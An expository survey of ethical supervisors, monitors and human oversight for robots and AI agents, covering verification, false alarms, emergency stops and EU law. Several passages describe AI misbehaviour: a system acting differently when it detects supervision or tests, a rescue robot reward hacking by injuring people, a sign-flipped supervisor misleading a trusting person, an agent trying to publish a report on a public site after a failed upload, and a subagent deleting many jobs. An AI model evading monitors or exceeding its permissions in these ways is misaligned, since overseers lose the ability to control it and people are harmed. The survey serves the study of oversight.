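Serious violations should be rare in a system that is fit for use, and this makes them hard to detect reliably. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation, and a supervisor detects 95% of violations but also raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted actions. In a million actions, there are 100 violations and 999,900 permitted actions:

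| False-alarm rate | Violations detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

In general, if $b$ is the share of actions that are violations, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{db}{db + f(1-b)}.$$

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a nurse who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to find 95 violations. She would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before she finished. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, half the alarms would be false.

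Test results can hide this problem. If half the cases in a test are violations, the supervisor with a 1% false-alarm rate looks excellent, because 99% of its alarms are real. ShieldAgent's lowest false-alarm rate is 4%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 420 would be real if the other figures in the earlier example stayed the same.

Acting only when a second supervisor agrees reduces false alarms, but much less if the two tend to make the same errors. If each had a 1% error rate and their errors were independent, about 47% of their joint alarms would be real. If their errors were as correlated as those of the language-model judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, only 1.6% would be.

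How much false alarms matter also depends on the intervention. If an alarm only makes the robot ask "Are you sure?", 10,000 of them spread over a million actions may be tolerable. If each one stops the robot while it is helping someone out of bed, they could cause more harm than the violations. The five missed violations will go unnoticed unless someone finds them another way.

### Intention and deception

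Some ethical rules are about why an agent acts. Arkin's governor includes one, the principle of double intention, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The principle requires soldiers to try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them. The governor implements this as a search for the least harmful way to attack. It tests the choice instead of the intention, a reasonable substitute here because civilians benefit from the safer option whatever the motive.

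Deception is harder to reduce to a test of behaviour. Suppose the robot tells a patient that the kitchen is closed when it is open. For this to be a lie, the statement must be false, the robot must have information that it is false, and the robot must say it in order to mislead her. A supervisor can use the kitchen's timetable to check whether the statement is false. It can check what information the robot has if the robot's software stores its beliefs explicitly, but a language model doesn't store a list of beliefs that the supervisor could read. The supervisor has to infer whether the robot meant to mislead the patient.

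Patterns over many statements can help, as they do with unequal treatment. If the robot only had an old timetable, it should sometimes say that the kitchen is open when it is closed. If errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability that 20 of them would all discourage patients from eating is about one in a million, so such a pattern has a systematic cause. The robot's training may have rewarded it for reducing requests, without giving it anything that could be called an intention, and the centre would need to fix that too.

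Such tests depend on the governed system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If the system can detect supervision and adjust its behaviour, the trace records little more than how it acts when supervised.

### Harm that appears later or elsewhere

A decision can look fair when it is made and still do damage over time. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that lends to eligible people from two groups at equal rates. If one group is poorer and defaults more often, the loans can lower that group's average credit score and widen the gap between the groups.

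Their monitor estimates that gap after every loan, using a *change function* that gives the amount each event moves a group's average. If a repayment adds one point to a person's score and a default subtracts one, then each event moves the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$. Suppose each group has 1,000 members and the bank makes 100 loans to each group. In the first group, 90 people repay and 10 default, so the average rises by 0.08. In the second, 40 repay and 60 default, so it falls by 0.02. The gap has grown by 0.1 points even though the bank approved the same number of loans for both groups.

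Henzinger and colleagues report tight estimates in simulations of lending and of a program that divides limited attention between places where incidents occur. Their monitor needs very little information about the bank's policy, which would suit an independent watchdog. But whoever supplies the change function must already know how the harm comes about. In the model, each repayment or default also happens in the same step as the loan, but it may actually come years later, after the bank has made thousands more loans under the same policy.

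A monitor can also miss harm when the people affected stop using the system, because they no longer appear in the trace it checks. Henzinger and colleagues mention voice assistants that understand native speakers better than others, which leads dissatisfied non-native speakers to give up. Suppose an assistant understands 95% of what native speakers say, but 90% for half of the non-native speakers and 50% for the other half. The non-native average is 70%, a gap of 25 points. If everyone in the worse-served half stops using the assistant, the measured gap falls to 5 points although the assistant hasn't improved. A monitor that also tracked how many people from each group still used the service would detect the loss. Henzinger and colleagues' method covers such measures, but only if someone thinks to include them.

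## Whether ethics belongs in a separate supervisor

Arkin's governor and the Ethical Layer are added to machines that could run without them. Svegliato and colleagues instead build the moral principle into their planner, so it limits which plans the planner can produce. Researchers disagree about which arrangement is better, and some critics think machines shouldn't make ethical judgements under either.

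A separate supervisor is attractive mainly because it can be small. Slocombe and Dennis (2021) explain in *Enforcing Machine Ethics* that engineers can keep it simple and predictable even if the rest of the system is a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. A small supervisor is also easier to replace when the law changes, and an outside inspector could examine it without access to the whole robot.

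People who want ethics inside the system reply that a veto comes after the planning. When the supervisor stopped the hospital robot outside the private room, it was already too late to deliver the medicine on time by another route. A separate part is also easier to remove. Slocombe and Dennis discuss Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, whose narrator is a security robot that has freed itself by hacking its "governor module". If the robot could think only in ethical terms, removing the ethics would leave it unable to think at all.

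A third group wants neither and thinks ethical responsibility belongs to designers and institutions. Slocombe and Dennis quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says machines don't need to debate right and wrong and should simply be "inherently safe and law abiding".

The argument that a separate supervisor is small enough to verify gets weaker as the supervisor has to understand more. Slocombe and Dennis compare a simple supervisor that forbids any action that kills someone with a complex one that would allow a death to save fifty people. The simple one is much easier to verify. The complex one needs a good grasp of the situation, so it starts to resemble the system it was supposed to check. A language-model judge such as the Superego is separate from the agent it supervises, but it is not small, and nobody can verify it as they would ten written rules.

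### What a model checker proved about a consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to formally verify a supervisor, Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and scores its danger. They rewrote the engine as a program so that a model checker could examine every possible execution, whereas the e-puck trials covered only the runs that took place.

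The new engine has a list of parties in order of priority, with people ahead of robots, and a severity score for each kind of outcome. Let $A_0$ be the set of available actions and $h_k(a)$ the total severity of action $a$ for the $k$th party on the list. The engine narrows the set one party at a time:

$$A_k = \{a \in A_{k-1} : h_k(a) \text{ is as low as possible}\}.$$

The supervisor keeps the actions best for people and then, among those, the ones best for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

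The researchers put this engine in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people started along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because people sometimes fell in when the hole lay between them and the robot, which would have fallen in trying to reach them. The researchers therefore checked the weaker property that a person in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to that person. They report that this held for both people.

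That is a little surprising, because the robot should have to abandon one person if both walked towards the hole at once. The property held because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner. Whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked the robot's path to the second person, so the property did not require the robot to save them. A separate probability calculation found that the first person never fell into the hole and the second fell into it 72% of the time.

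So the robot rescued everyone it could safely reach, but it put itself where it often couldn't reach people. The engine had no reason to object when the robot moved there, since nobody was in danger yet. The researchers found this problem, which the hospital robot also had, by examining the whole system, not through a proof about the supervisor.

The wording of the property matters too. In the paper, the formula has the form

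$$\Box(\text{danger} \land \text{path}) \rightarrow \Box\,\lnot\text{fallen},$$

where $\Box$ means "always". By the usual conventions, this covers only a person who is in danger and reachable at every moment, which is far weaker than the property that the researchers describe in words. It is probably a slip in the brackets. But a model checker proves the formula it receives, so someone has to check that the formula expresses what people wanted.

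Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with a random selection from four possible outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action could have any of 16 combinations of outcomes, so there were $16^4 = 65{,}536$ cases, and the model checker explored them all. It proved that the engine selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if all the other actions do too. It also proved that the engine sacrifices the robot only if every alternative would put the robot or a person in the hole or involve a person in a collision.

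This is better evidence for a separate supervisor than the grid is, because it holds regardless of the robot's surroundings. It shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to the predictions it receives, but not that the predictions or priorities are right. Dennis and colleagues say that people must decide the priorities elsewhere, that the engine rates a given outcome as equally bad in every context, and that it looks only one action ahead.

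The test cases also left out crowds, because each outcome could occur only once per action. The engine adds up the severity for everyone affected. With Winfield's scores of 10 for a fatal fall and 4 for a low-speed collision, three pedestrians hit at low speed would count as 12, so the engine would apparently choose to let one person fall to her death instead. A test in which one action harmed three people would have revealed this.

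The proof also covers a new program, from a prototype that took less than a week to build. The engine on the real e-pucks chose actions by a weighted sum instead of narrowing a list, and nobody had verified that code.

Verification does not require a separate component either. Dennis and colleagues mention earlier work on autonomous vehicles in which the vehicle's main decision-making program used ethical principles to constrain its choice of plans. There, the researchers proved that the program never carries out a plan it has classed as unethical if it has an ethical one, and that otherwise it picks the least unethical plan. Both programs had explicit logic that a model checker could analyze. A separate component is most useful when the rest of the system has no such logic.

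### Programs that oversee other programs

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) take separation further in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposing a whole class of oversight programs called "AI Guardians". They argue that people can't oversee AI systems unaided, because the systems continue to learn after release, act on their own and are often opaque even to their programmers.

They describe several roles:

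| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing |
| Auditor | Examines the treatment decisions that a medical program recommends to a hospital |
| Monitor | Travels in a driverless car and checks that it doesn't learn to speed from other drivers |
| Enforcer | Warns a military contractor about repeated hacking and, if it does nothing, alerts its clients or suspends its clearance |
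| Ethics bot | Infers the owner's moral preferences from past behaviour and passes them to the owner's devices |

Only the monitor closely resembles the supervisors that check a robot's actions as it works. The interrogator and auditor look for causes and patterns in past events, and the enforcer acts against an organisation instead of a machine.

Etzioni and Etzioni separate values that a community enforces by law, such as the ban on theft, from those it leaves to individuals, such as whether to give to charity. The ethics bot covers only the second kind, so it supplies only part of the framework. It follows the user's values instead of the manufacturer's or the government's. For example, it might detect a user's concern for the environment and instruct her financial software to buy shares only in green companies.

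A person's values are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A diabetic patient who has bought biscuits every week for years may value them more than her diet, or she may wish she could stop. Her shopping records look the same in both cases, so a robot that followed them could help her continue a habit she wants to break.

Etzioni and Etzioni think a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects but very reliable. The comparison works well for the monitor in the car, which needs only the car's speed and the local limit, but poorly for the auditor. A circuit breaker checks one quantity against a fixed threshold, and a hospital cannot judge that way whether a doctor should have rejected the program's advice.

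They say people should oversee the guardian programs. Manufacturers and owners would introduce some of these programs, and courts and law enforcement would use others. Every program, including the guardians, would have an off switch, and the people who build and use it would remain responsible for it.

This answer is in tension with the reason for having guardians. If people can't follow what an opaque, learning system is doing, they can't easily follow an opaque, learning guardian either, and having an off switch doesn't mean they will know when to use it. The proposal works much better if the guardians are simple enough to inspect, as the car's monitor could be. For the harder roles, people may have to choose between a guardian they understand and one that can do the work.

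### An emergency stop may come too late

Much research on controlling AI has concerned the off switch. A program that learns from rewards might learn to avoid being interrupted, because an interruption reduces its rewards. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, describe several remedies. One adjusts the learning method so that interruptions don't affect what the program learns. Another moves the program into a simulated world where it can do no harm, without the program detecting the change.

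Arnold and Scheutz grant that these methods may work, but object that somebody still has to know when to press the button. If people wait until the system misbehaves, the harm has begun. To act earlier, they need a way to detect a violation in advance, which the button doesn't provide. The system may also have been learning the wrong thing for months. In one of Arnold and Scheutz's examples, a driverless car gradually loses its ability to recognise pedestrians waiting at crossings, because recognising them made it slow down. Nobody would see a reason to stop the car until it drove through a crossing at speed.

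The same complaint applies to supervisors that check each action against what the car's own software reports. If the software missed a pedestrian, such a supervisor would miss the pedestrian too and permit the car's speed.

Their ideal is a system with explicit ethical principles throughout its design, so that engineers can predict how it will behave. But they expect most AI systems to be built differently, and they doubt that anyone could force all designers to adopt one architecture. For those systems they propose an "ethical core", which treats the system as a black box and tests it again and again while it is in use:

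1. At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulation to what the system's sensors are currently receiving.
2. It makes an exact copy of the system's software and runs the copy in the simulation. The original continues its work.
3. It gives the copy a task that raises an ethical problem with a known right answer, and watches what the copy does.
4. If the copy passes, the core deletes or stores it. If it fails, the core takes control of the real machine, brings it to a safe state and shuts it down.

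The core runs beneath the governed system's software, at a level the system can't read or change. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a rescue robot that earns credit for every injured person it reports and has learned that it can quickly find more people to report by injuring healthy ones. In the simulation, the robot would attack simulated people, and the core would stop it before it encountered real people.

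Testing the system across scenarios would catch problems that a check on single actions can miss, because it tests what the system has become disposed to do. How many it catches depends on the number and variety of scenarios. If a robot would misbehave in one scenario out of a hundred, it would have a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and a 95% chance of exposing the problem would require 299 tests. Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing is no guarantee. They also say that the scenarios must be close to what the system will really face, and that they do not yet have a way to handle harm that builds up slowly or to distinguish a system that causes a violation from one that merely allows it.

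The copy must also be unable to detect that it is in a test. They compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised test conditions and ran more cleanly. Part of their defence is that writing an ethical problem together with its answer is computationally easy, while solving one is hard, so the system would struggle to fake a solution. That helps against a system that can't work out the right answer, but not against one that can and would act on it only when something about the scene looked artificial.

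Arnold and Scheutz would prefer ethics to run through the whole system, but the ethical core is in one way more separate than Arkin's governor, because the governed system has no contact with it. They disagree with supporters of supervisors mostly about timing. They want to test the system's decisions before a dangerous situation arises and keep the shutdown as a last resort.

### One changed line

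In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) raise a different worry, that an ethical supervisor contains most of what a harmful robot would need. They tested this with a version of their Ethical Layer and two NAO robots, one standing in for a person.

The robots played a game in an arena with two large buttons on the floor. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. The stand-in picked one without information about which was which and walked towards it. The assistant had this information, and about once a second the layer compared five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. The layer predicted that the stand-in would follow any advice.

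The preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gives the scoring. The layer predicts how far from the wrong button each party will end up and converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1, using the same curve as in the Asimov experiments. Call the person's score $q_h$ and the robot's $q_r$. The researchers changed only the line that sets the total, and the layer then enforced the action with the highest total:

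| Version | Total score | Stand-in heads for the right button | Stand-in heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Does nothing | Points to the right button, and the stand-in switches |
| Competitive | $q_r$ | Takes the right button itself and blocks the stand-in | Takes the right button and lets the stand-in lose |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Points to the wrong button, and the stand-in switches | Does nothing |

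The aggressive robot uses the stand-in's trust to make the stand-in lose, though it gains nothing by doing so. The published plots show three repetitions of each case, which is enough because the result follows from the formula.

Vanderelst and Winfield themselves call their result "hardly surprising", and much of it applies to any software that looks for the best option. If someone reversed the sign in a satnav, it would search for the slowest route. A reversed sign in a hospital's dosing program could kill people, even if the program contained no ethics.

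Two features more particular to this kind of supervisor make it useful to an attacker. First, to protect people, it needs a model of what they want, where they are going and whose advice they will take. A robot without that model couldn't mislead anyone so efficiently. Second, it can impose its own choice on the robot. A supervisor that can only veto is less useful to an attacker, because a reversed veto still lets through only what the governed system has proposed. A reversed version of Arkin's governor would be catastrophic because the software beneath it proposes attacks, but a reversed veto would mostly be a nuisance on a robot that only proposes to fetch water or remind patients about exercise.

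The published version lists three ways the change might come about. A manufacturer could slip in behaviour that exploits customers. A user or engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Or a hacker could alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious. They accept that a car without explicit ethics is vulnerable too, but think an ethical one would be much easier to turn into a weapon, because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules in one place.

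That small number of rules also makes it possible to verify a supervisor. Slocombe and Dennis describe the supervisor as a single point of failure that engineers have deliberately made easy to analyse, but it also leaves only one place to guard. An inspector could compare the scoring line with the approved version in seconds, and a model checker would reject a reversed consequence engine at once, because the engine would select actions that put people in the hole when other actions didn't. A corrupting change to a large neural network that had learned its ethics in training might be much harder both to make and to find.

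These checks work only if someone repeats them after the robot leaves the factory. Both versions of the paper discuss having the robot confirm its rules with a secure server. A robot that fails the check shuts down in the preprint but carries on without its ethical rules in the published version. Neither default is safe in every situation. An attacker who blocks the connection can stop a care robot while it is supporting a patient if the default is to shut down, or switch off the supervisor if the default is to carry on.

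The two versions also differ in their conclusions. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield supported ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse. By 2018, they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. The experiments were the same, so the change came from how they judged the risk of tampering. That risk depends on how well companies protect their software, which the arena experiments couldn't test.

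### Objections to building moral machines

Some critics object to the whole project. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine six reasons given for building machines capable of moral reasoning: that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public needs them to trust robots, that they would prevent immoral use, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would teach us about human morality. They find all six inadequate and conclude that machine ethicists must produce better reasons, and that companies should not develop such machines commercially until then.

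Among the reasons for giving machines ethics, preventing harm matters most for supervisors. A microwave oven that switches off when someone opens the door prevents harm without moral reasoning. If safety is the aim, engineers can build more devices like that and leave ethics to the people who decide where robots should work.

This argument is persuasive for ovens but less so for the patient who asks for a biscuit, because the safest action may not be the best one. Refusing helps control her blood glucose but overrides her choice. If a robot without an ethics module always refuses, somebody has still decided that safety comes before autonomy, and has hidden that decision in an ordinary setting. A supervisor at least makes the decision visible, so people can dispute it.

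A critic could answer that the robot should call a nurse instead of handling the request, which challenges the claim about inevitability. Institutions hardly need ethical supervisors if they can keep robots out of such situations, but the case for supervisors is much stronger if they can't, or if patients would then wait an hour for a nurse. The strength of the case therefore depends on staffing and on what people want from robots as much as on philosophy.

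In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the machine ethicists Poulsen, Anderson and colleagues went through the six reasons in turn and found that they disagreed about them. Each had their own reasons for the work, though all thought the scientific study of artificial moral agents had considerable value. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the field rests on those six reasons, but it doesn't answer the call for a commercial halt, since a laboratory can study machines that no company sells. Winfield, one of the group, had expressed doubts about ethical driverless cars a year earlier. The two positions are consistent if he favours the research but is wary of the product.

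A halt on artificial moral agents would also need to define them. Poulsen and colleagues use the term for machines explicitly designed to behave ethically and for machines that merely avoid unethical consequences. A halt that included the second kind might cover an aircraft's ground-proximity warning. If the halt covered only machines that reason about ethics, a company could sell a care robot without a supervisor but not the same robot with one, which seems backwards.

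A supervisor can be useful without being a moral person if it applies a standard that people have set, as a smoke alarm does. Robert Sparrow argues that moral machines are impossible. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023), which replies to him, reports his view that ethics is more complex, more personal and in many ways more subjective than machine ethicists recognise. If he is right, a nurse's apology to a patient may matter partly because it is hers, and a robot that said the same words would not have apologised. His argument counts mainly against describing a supervisor as more than a device that applies people's standards.

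Vanderelst and Winfield insist that robots are tools and that people are responsible for how robots behave. Calling a supervisor the robot's conscience could obscure that responsibility. A clinic's managers, for example, might find it easier to blame the supervisor for a bad decision that they had written into its rules.

### Findings that would favour each position

Researchers could test some of this disagreement by giving one robot one set of rules, applying the rules through a separate supervisor, through the planner, and through both, and counting violations and unfinished tasks. Neufeld's Pac-Man tests come closest to this experiment. In the small maze, combining filtering with penalties during training worked best overall. That result favours using both, at least when the policy can learn and the game has one ghost.

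Engineers could also use supervisors' records to check whether, after each veto, the governed system still had an acceptable way to finish its task. If it nearly always did, late vetoes would be a minor problem and a separate supervisor would usually be enough. If many vetoes left only bad options, as at A3 on the hospital floor, ethics would have to be part of the planning.

The case for separation also depends on supervisors staying small. It would be much stronger if a verified supervisor worked for years in a real clinic without needing so many exceptions that nobody could check it. If attackers regularly altered supervisors in the field without the owners noticing, that would weaken the case.

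To support the view that machines need only be safe, someone could compare a robot supervised by the Ethical Layer or a set of SLEEC rules with a much simpler robot that has ordinary safety devices and calls a person whenever a request is unusual. If patients came to no more harm with the simpler robot, felt no less respected and didn't wait much longer for help, a clinic would have little reason to buy the supervisor.

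## What happens after a violation is found

A supervisor can correctly identify a violation and still cause harm by responding badly. The best response depends largely on what the robot is doing at the time.

Blocking works well when doing nothing is harmless. When Arkin's governor blocked the attack on the funeral, the aircraft could fly on. But it is dangerous to block an action that somebody needs, as with the home-care robot whose rule forbade it to call for help when a person was unconscious.

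When a supervisor blocks an action, a software agent can often find another way to do its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a supervisor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The supervisor blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

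Replacing an action helps when a better one is available and time is short, but it demands much more of the supervisor than blocking does. To block a wrong dose of medicine, a supervisor only has to detect that the dose is wrong. Replacing it also requires working out the right dose, and if the supervisor makes a mistake, the robot will give the wrong dose that the supervisor chose.

Asking a person makes sense when they have a fact or preference that the supervisor lacks, which is why the Superego agent asks the user when two constitutions conflict. It fails when nobody can answer in time, or when the questions come so often that people stop reading them. Recording a violation doesn't stop it, but can help people prevent later ones. Recording also collects private information about everyone nearby.

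### Matching the response to the risk

A supervisor is rarely certain that an action is a violation, so it has to weigh the cost of intervening against the harm it might prevent. Let $p$ be the probability that the action really is a violation and $H$ the harm it would then do. Let $c$ be the cost of using an intervention, whether or not the alarm is real, and $e$ the share of the harm that the intervention prevents. The expected cost is

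$$C = c + (1-e)\,pH.$$

With $H = 100$ and invented values for the rest, the interventions compare as follows:

| Intervention | $c$ | $e$ | Expected cost | Best when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0 | 0% | $100p$ | below 4% |
| Ask a person | 2 | 50% | $2 + 50p$ | 4% to 15% |
| Block the action | 5 | 70% | $5 + 30p$ | 15% to 50% |
| Stop the system | 20 | 100% | $20$ | above 50% |

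Blocking prevents only part of the harm here because the governed system may try something similar again. In the earlier example of rare violations, where only 0.9% of alarms were real, the supervisor should just record the alarm. More serious harm would lower all three thresholds.

The harm caused by stopping a system can also change from one second to the next. For example, a robot may be lifting an undressed patient from her bed into a wheelchair when a visitor opens the door. The supervisor correctly detects that the robot is exposing her to people in the corridor, which a privacy rule forbids. But if it stops the robot or blocks its next movement, she will hang in mid-air in full view until a nurse arrives.

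If stopping and blocking each carried a penalty of 60 at that moment, neither would ever be the best choice in the table, even if the violation were certain. The robot should finish the transfer, ask the visitor to shut the door, and record what happened. An emergency stop would come at the worst point in the task, whereas the earlier objection was that such stops come too late. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each stage of a task. The robot can stand still before the lift, but once the lift has started it has to finish or lower her back onto the bed.

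### A robot that steps into a conversation

Arkin's first governor could only permit or suppress an attack. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015) adapts it to a setting where doing nothing may be wrong. Parkinson's disease can weaken a patient's facial muscles until she looks blank whatever she feels. Caregivers then misread her, which harms both the relationship and her care. The robot sits with the patient and caregiver and decides whether to intervene when someone's dignity is at risk.

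The design is close to the original governor's, except that each rule now leads to a response instead of a veto. There are four prohibitions and two obligations:

| Rule | What triggers it | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above her average from the first few minutes | Suggest calming down |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words | Suggest calming down |
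| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks such as "uh-huh" | Suggest calming down |
| No withdrawal | The patient is silent for too long | Ask if she feels bad, or tell a joke |
| Stay in the session | The patient is out of her seat for too long | Ask her to come back |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or caregiver | Say that it isn't safe and ask them to stop |

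The list of risks comes partly from the patient's medical history and her doctor's instructions. If several rules apply, the robot responds aloud only to the one with the highest priority, but it can add gestures for the others if its body allows. It also keeps a short history of its interventions so it doesn't repeat one that has already failed.

The rules about anger come mainly from a 2006 guide to outpatient treatment for substance abuse, and partly from the American Psychological Association's advice on controlling anger and an article for health workers on handling angry patients. The rules about withdrawal and leaving come from research on rapport between therapists and patients. These are clinical sources, but the main one concerns a different group of patients. Parkinson's often makes people's voices softer, so a robot applying the rule against withdrawal could mistake a symptom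 for reluctance, the kind of misreading it is supposed to prevent.

Another problem is that the first five rules monitor only the patient, although Shim and Arkin want to protect both people's dignity. If the caregiver shouted at her, no rule would apply unless the situation counted as a safety risk. The rule about staying is also questionable, because an adult is usually entitled to leave a therapy session, and a robot that calls her back may threaten her dignity more than her leaving does.

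An occupational therapist with expertise in Parkinson's reviewed the rules and wanted them to put safety before everything else, make more use of each patient's medical history, and avoid responses that blame the patient. Shim and Arkin changed the design accordingly. They then planned to film a robot responding to stressful scenes during a task such as sorting the week's medicine, show the videos to focus groups of patients and caregivers, and finally run a test in a clinic. The focus groups are the most useful part of this plan, because the patients could say whether they would want the robot to intervene at all.

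### People as the last check

Designers often rely on a person to catch whatever the supervisor gets wrong. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes three ways to do this, drawn from the debate about autonomous weapons. People can confine the system to certain areas or conditions, control every critical event themselves, or watch throughout and intervene when necessary. At the rehabilitation centre, staff might keep the robot out of bedrooms, have a nurse approve every snack, or have a nurse watch the robot on a screen.

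In the first method, people set the limits in advance, so no one has to react quickly. The other two depend on someone paying attention while the system runs, and there is a lot of evidence that people do this badly.

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reviews problems with human oversight in defence and other fields. People who only watch a machine lose track of what it is doing, and their own skills get worse. The longer it performs well, the more they trust it, so they may ignore their own judgement when it goes wrong. Organisations sometimes respond to slow or ineffective operators by automating more. The American Patriot missile system has attacked friendly forces and reported targets that didn't exist. A US Army investigation found that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and operators commonly lost track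 of aircraft.

Anthropic has measured how well people check a software agent. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands, and Anthropic reports that they approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people weren't reading them. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured.

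| Result for the dangerous command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tester and auto mode both blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode, the automated check Anthropic was proposing to use instead, caught 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

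A second check by a person would have added very little. Together, the tester and auto mode would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, an even lower rate than for the rest.

These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose if a command deleted somebody's files. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. But even if people caught three times as many commands in real use, they would still miss more than half.

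The earlier table is based on the assumption that asking a person prevents half the harm. If asking prevents only 13.6%, its expected loss becomes $2 + 86.4p$, and it is never the best option. The supervisor should just record the alarm when $p$ is below about 7% and block the action when it is above that.

Asking people for approval works better when the requests are less frequent and more interesting. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. People may have an opinion about a plan, but the fiftieth request to run a command just interrupts them. Similarly, a nurse would give more thought to a patient's snack policy for the week than to each individual snack.

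Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

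### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

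- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item covers the patient in mid-air, because the law requires a safe halt, not just a fast one. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

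These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A care robot that counts as a medical device and needs assessment by an outside body would generally fall under the later date.

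Article 14's requirements are sensible, but a provider could supply a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a training course, and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command but mostly didn't. To test whether its oversight is effective, a provider could copy that experiment, inserting known violations with safeguards so that approving one does no damage, and count how many its reviewers catch. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of violations independently, together they would catch only about 25%.

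### Recording what happened

When neither the supervisor nor a person prevents a violation, someone has to find out what went wrong. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would record what the robot sensed, did and decided, and when.

For the patient whose smartwatch reported a glucose of 78 when the true value was 64, a useful record would include the reading, the cut-off, the version of the rules and the clause that applied. If a nurse had taken a blood sample at ten past three, an investigator could compare it with the recorded reading and see that the robot had applied a good rule to an incorrect reading. If the log contained only "request refused", the investigator couldn't tell whether the sensor or the rule was at fault.

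Recorders are most useful when they work independently of the supervisor, because a switch that turns off both leaves no record of what happened while the supervisor was off. Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations without its filters for dangerous biological content for nearly a year, up to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the log of what the filter would have flagged. Investigators could still go back to the raw transcripts. These were chats, not agents acting on their own, but the lesson applies to robots too.

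Another case had no such fallback. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own account, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring didn't cover the employee's use or the agents, so people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the incident.

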